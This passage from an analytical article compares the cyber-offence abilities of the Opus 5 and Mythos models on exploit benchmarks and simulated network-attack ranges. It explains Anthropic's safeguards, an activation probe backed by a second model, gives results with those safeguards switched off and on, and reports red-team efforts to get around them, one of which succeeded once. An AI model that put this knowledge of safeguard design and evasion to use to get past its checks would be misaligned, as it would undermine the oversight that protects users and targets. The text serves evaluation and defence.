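| Finding flaws | Much better | Nearly equal |
| Writing exploits | Much better | Clearly worse |

The right-hand column shows strong components and a weaker composite skill, which resembles what a developer wants from selective removal. The effect is limited, though, because the left-hand column shows that the composite skill still grew a great deal from one release to the next. Coding benchmarks also don't cover every component, since they mostly test programming and some debugging.

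### Attacking a network

An attacker doesn't always need to write a difficult exploit, and Opus 5 does much better when that part matters less. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. Anthropic reprints the institute's findings:

| Range | Opus 5 | Mythos models |
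|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network | 8 complete runs in 10 | Comparable |
| Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences | No complete run; reached step 22 of 23 | No complete run; both reached step 21 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | No complete run; 3 of 5 flags at best | Mythos Preview completed 3 runs in 10; Mythos 5 completed none |

The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack a small company network with weak security once it had access, and was about as capable of this as the two Mythos models. This result is compatible with the large gap in exploit development because the institute builds its ranges around common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can make a lot of progress by finding and linking these weaknesses, so models can score equally on a range even if they differ in their skill at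 writing new exploits.

The results are also quite uncertain. With eight successes in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the test could miss quite a large difference between models. On Doing Life, Opus 5 reached the furthest step of any model but completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. Results also depend on the set-up. Bathgate reports that in April the institute found that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step company network attack in only three of ten attempts. If it later performed comparably to Opus 5, which succeeded in eight of ten, the model or the test conditions had probably changed. The token limit may have been different, and Epoch AI notes that evaluators have tested more than one version of Mythos Preview.

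These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no human defenders, the systems recorded signs of attack without responding to them, and the model started with a foothold and a goal. The institute drew no strong conclusion about attacks on industrial systems. It also expected a larger token budget to improve the results, so a failure on Cooling Tower doesn't show that Opus 5 lacks the skill.

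The range results are more worrying for a developer trying to hold back exploit development. Opus 5's weakness compared with Mythos 5 does little to protect a company that runs old software and reuses passwords.

### Why this isn't a controlled experiment

If Mythos 5 is treated as the model with cyber training and Opus 5 as the model without it, the gap between them can look like the effect of leaving the training out. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* comes close to this reading, describing the gap as an outcome that Anthropic presents as deliberate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes the model's weakness in cyber offence partly to training it did not receive.

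That may well be part of the explanation, but the models differ in other ways. thezvi also implies that Mythos is a larger model, and says that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 and runs faster. A larger model may be more reliable over a long task. Under the 20-step illustration, the ExploitBench results correspond to 93% success per step for Opus 5 and 94% for Mythos 5. A general difference in reliability that small could produce the whole gap in complete exploits on that test, while barely affecting short tasks such as triggering a crash.

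If Mythos 5 were generally more reliable, it should also do better on long coding projects, but Anthropic says that Opus 5 is comparable to it on many tests and sometimes ahead. This is some evidence against the explanation, though the comparison would be more convincing if it used harmless projects of the same length as the exploits, like those in the invented evaluation.

The Opus 5 card describes only the cyber training that Opus 5 went without, so it is also unclear how much Mythos 5 had. Nor is it clear whether Opus 4.8 had more cyber training than Opus 5, less, or about the same, so nobody outside the company can say how Opus 4.8's training contributed to the difference between those two models.

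Opus 5 isn't a reference model either, since it wasn't kept away from the target skill. A proper experiment would give two copies of a partly trained model the same further training in coding, but give only one of them cyber tasks as well. Testing how well both copies code, find flaws and write exploits would show how much of the skill comes from the cyber tasks and how much develops without them. Outsiders can't run this experiment, or check how quickly further training would bring Opus 5 up to the level of Mythos 5, because Anthropic doesn't release the parameters.

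### With the safeguards on

Ordinary users don't get the skills in these tables, because Anthropic puts safeguards around the models it sells. On Opus 5, a probe first reads the model's internal activations during every conversation. If the probe finds signs of harmful cyber work, a second language model examines the conversation and helps decide whether to block it. In the May card, Anthropic reports results for two Opus models with their safeguards off and on, in percent:

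| Test and measure | Opus 4.7, off → on | Opus 4.8, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaw reproduced in one attempt | 73.1 → 7.1 | 78.8 → 1.0 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial control | 35.2 → 0 | 68.8 → 0 |
| Firefox 147: full exploit | 1.2 → 0 | 8.8 → 0 |

Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.7 at reproducing flaws, but it appears worse when the safeguards are on. An evaluator who could test only the finished product would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. On the Firefox test, the same evaluator would record 0 successes in 250 attempts for Opus 4.8 and, by the usual calculation, could claim with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1.2%. That would be true of the product under those conditions, but the model without the safeguards succeeds 8.8% of the time.

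This is a clear case of suppression, because the safeguards can be switched off without changing the model. Anthropic removes some of the blocks for security professionals who apply and are accepted to its Cyber Verification Program, so that they can do work such as testing a client's defences.

The safeguards also treat finding flaws differently from exploiting them. For Opus 5, Anthropic allows every user to look for flaws in source code, because programmers need to do this to write secure software. It still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often don't have the source code. It also still blocks exploit development by default. A developer who used unlearning instead would have to build a similar distinction into the model itself, where it would be harder to change later. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expects the safeguards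 on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. When they do intervene in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

Anthropic tested the safeguards on an early version of Opus 5 by letting an automated attacker send up to 400 requests per task, and reports a very low success rate. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 100 hours trying to get around the safeguards and completed one task, using prompts written for that task. Two other outside companies, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, completed none. These results are reassuring about misuse through Anthropic's service, but they are not evidence that Opus 5 lacks the skill. If somebody stole the parameters, the results with safeguards off would be a better guide to what the thief could do.

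### The models that followed

By early October, Anthropic had released several newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in September. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as its most capable general release, matching or exceeding Mythos 5.1 on many tests. The summary doesn't include a score for exploit development or information on whether the company again avoided cyber training. If Opus 5.5 has caught up with the Mythos models at exploit development too, the gap seen in July lasted only about two months.

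The hub does report how often these models refuse harmful requests. Anthropic gave them 61 coding requests that break its rules, such as writing malware, and ran each one ten times without the extra safeguards. The refusal rates have no obvious relation to what the models can do. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5%, and Haiku 5.5, a small and much less capable model, refused 84.3%.
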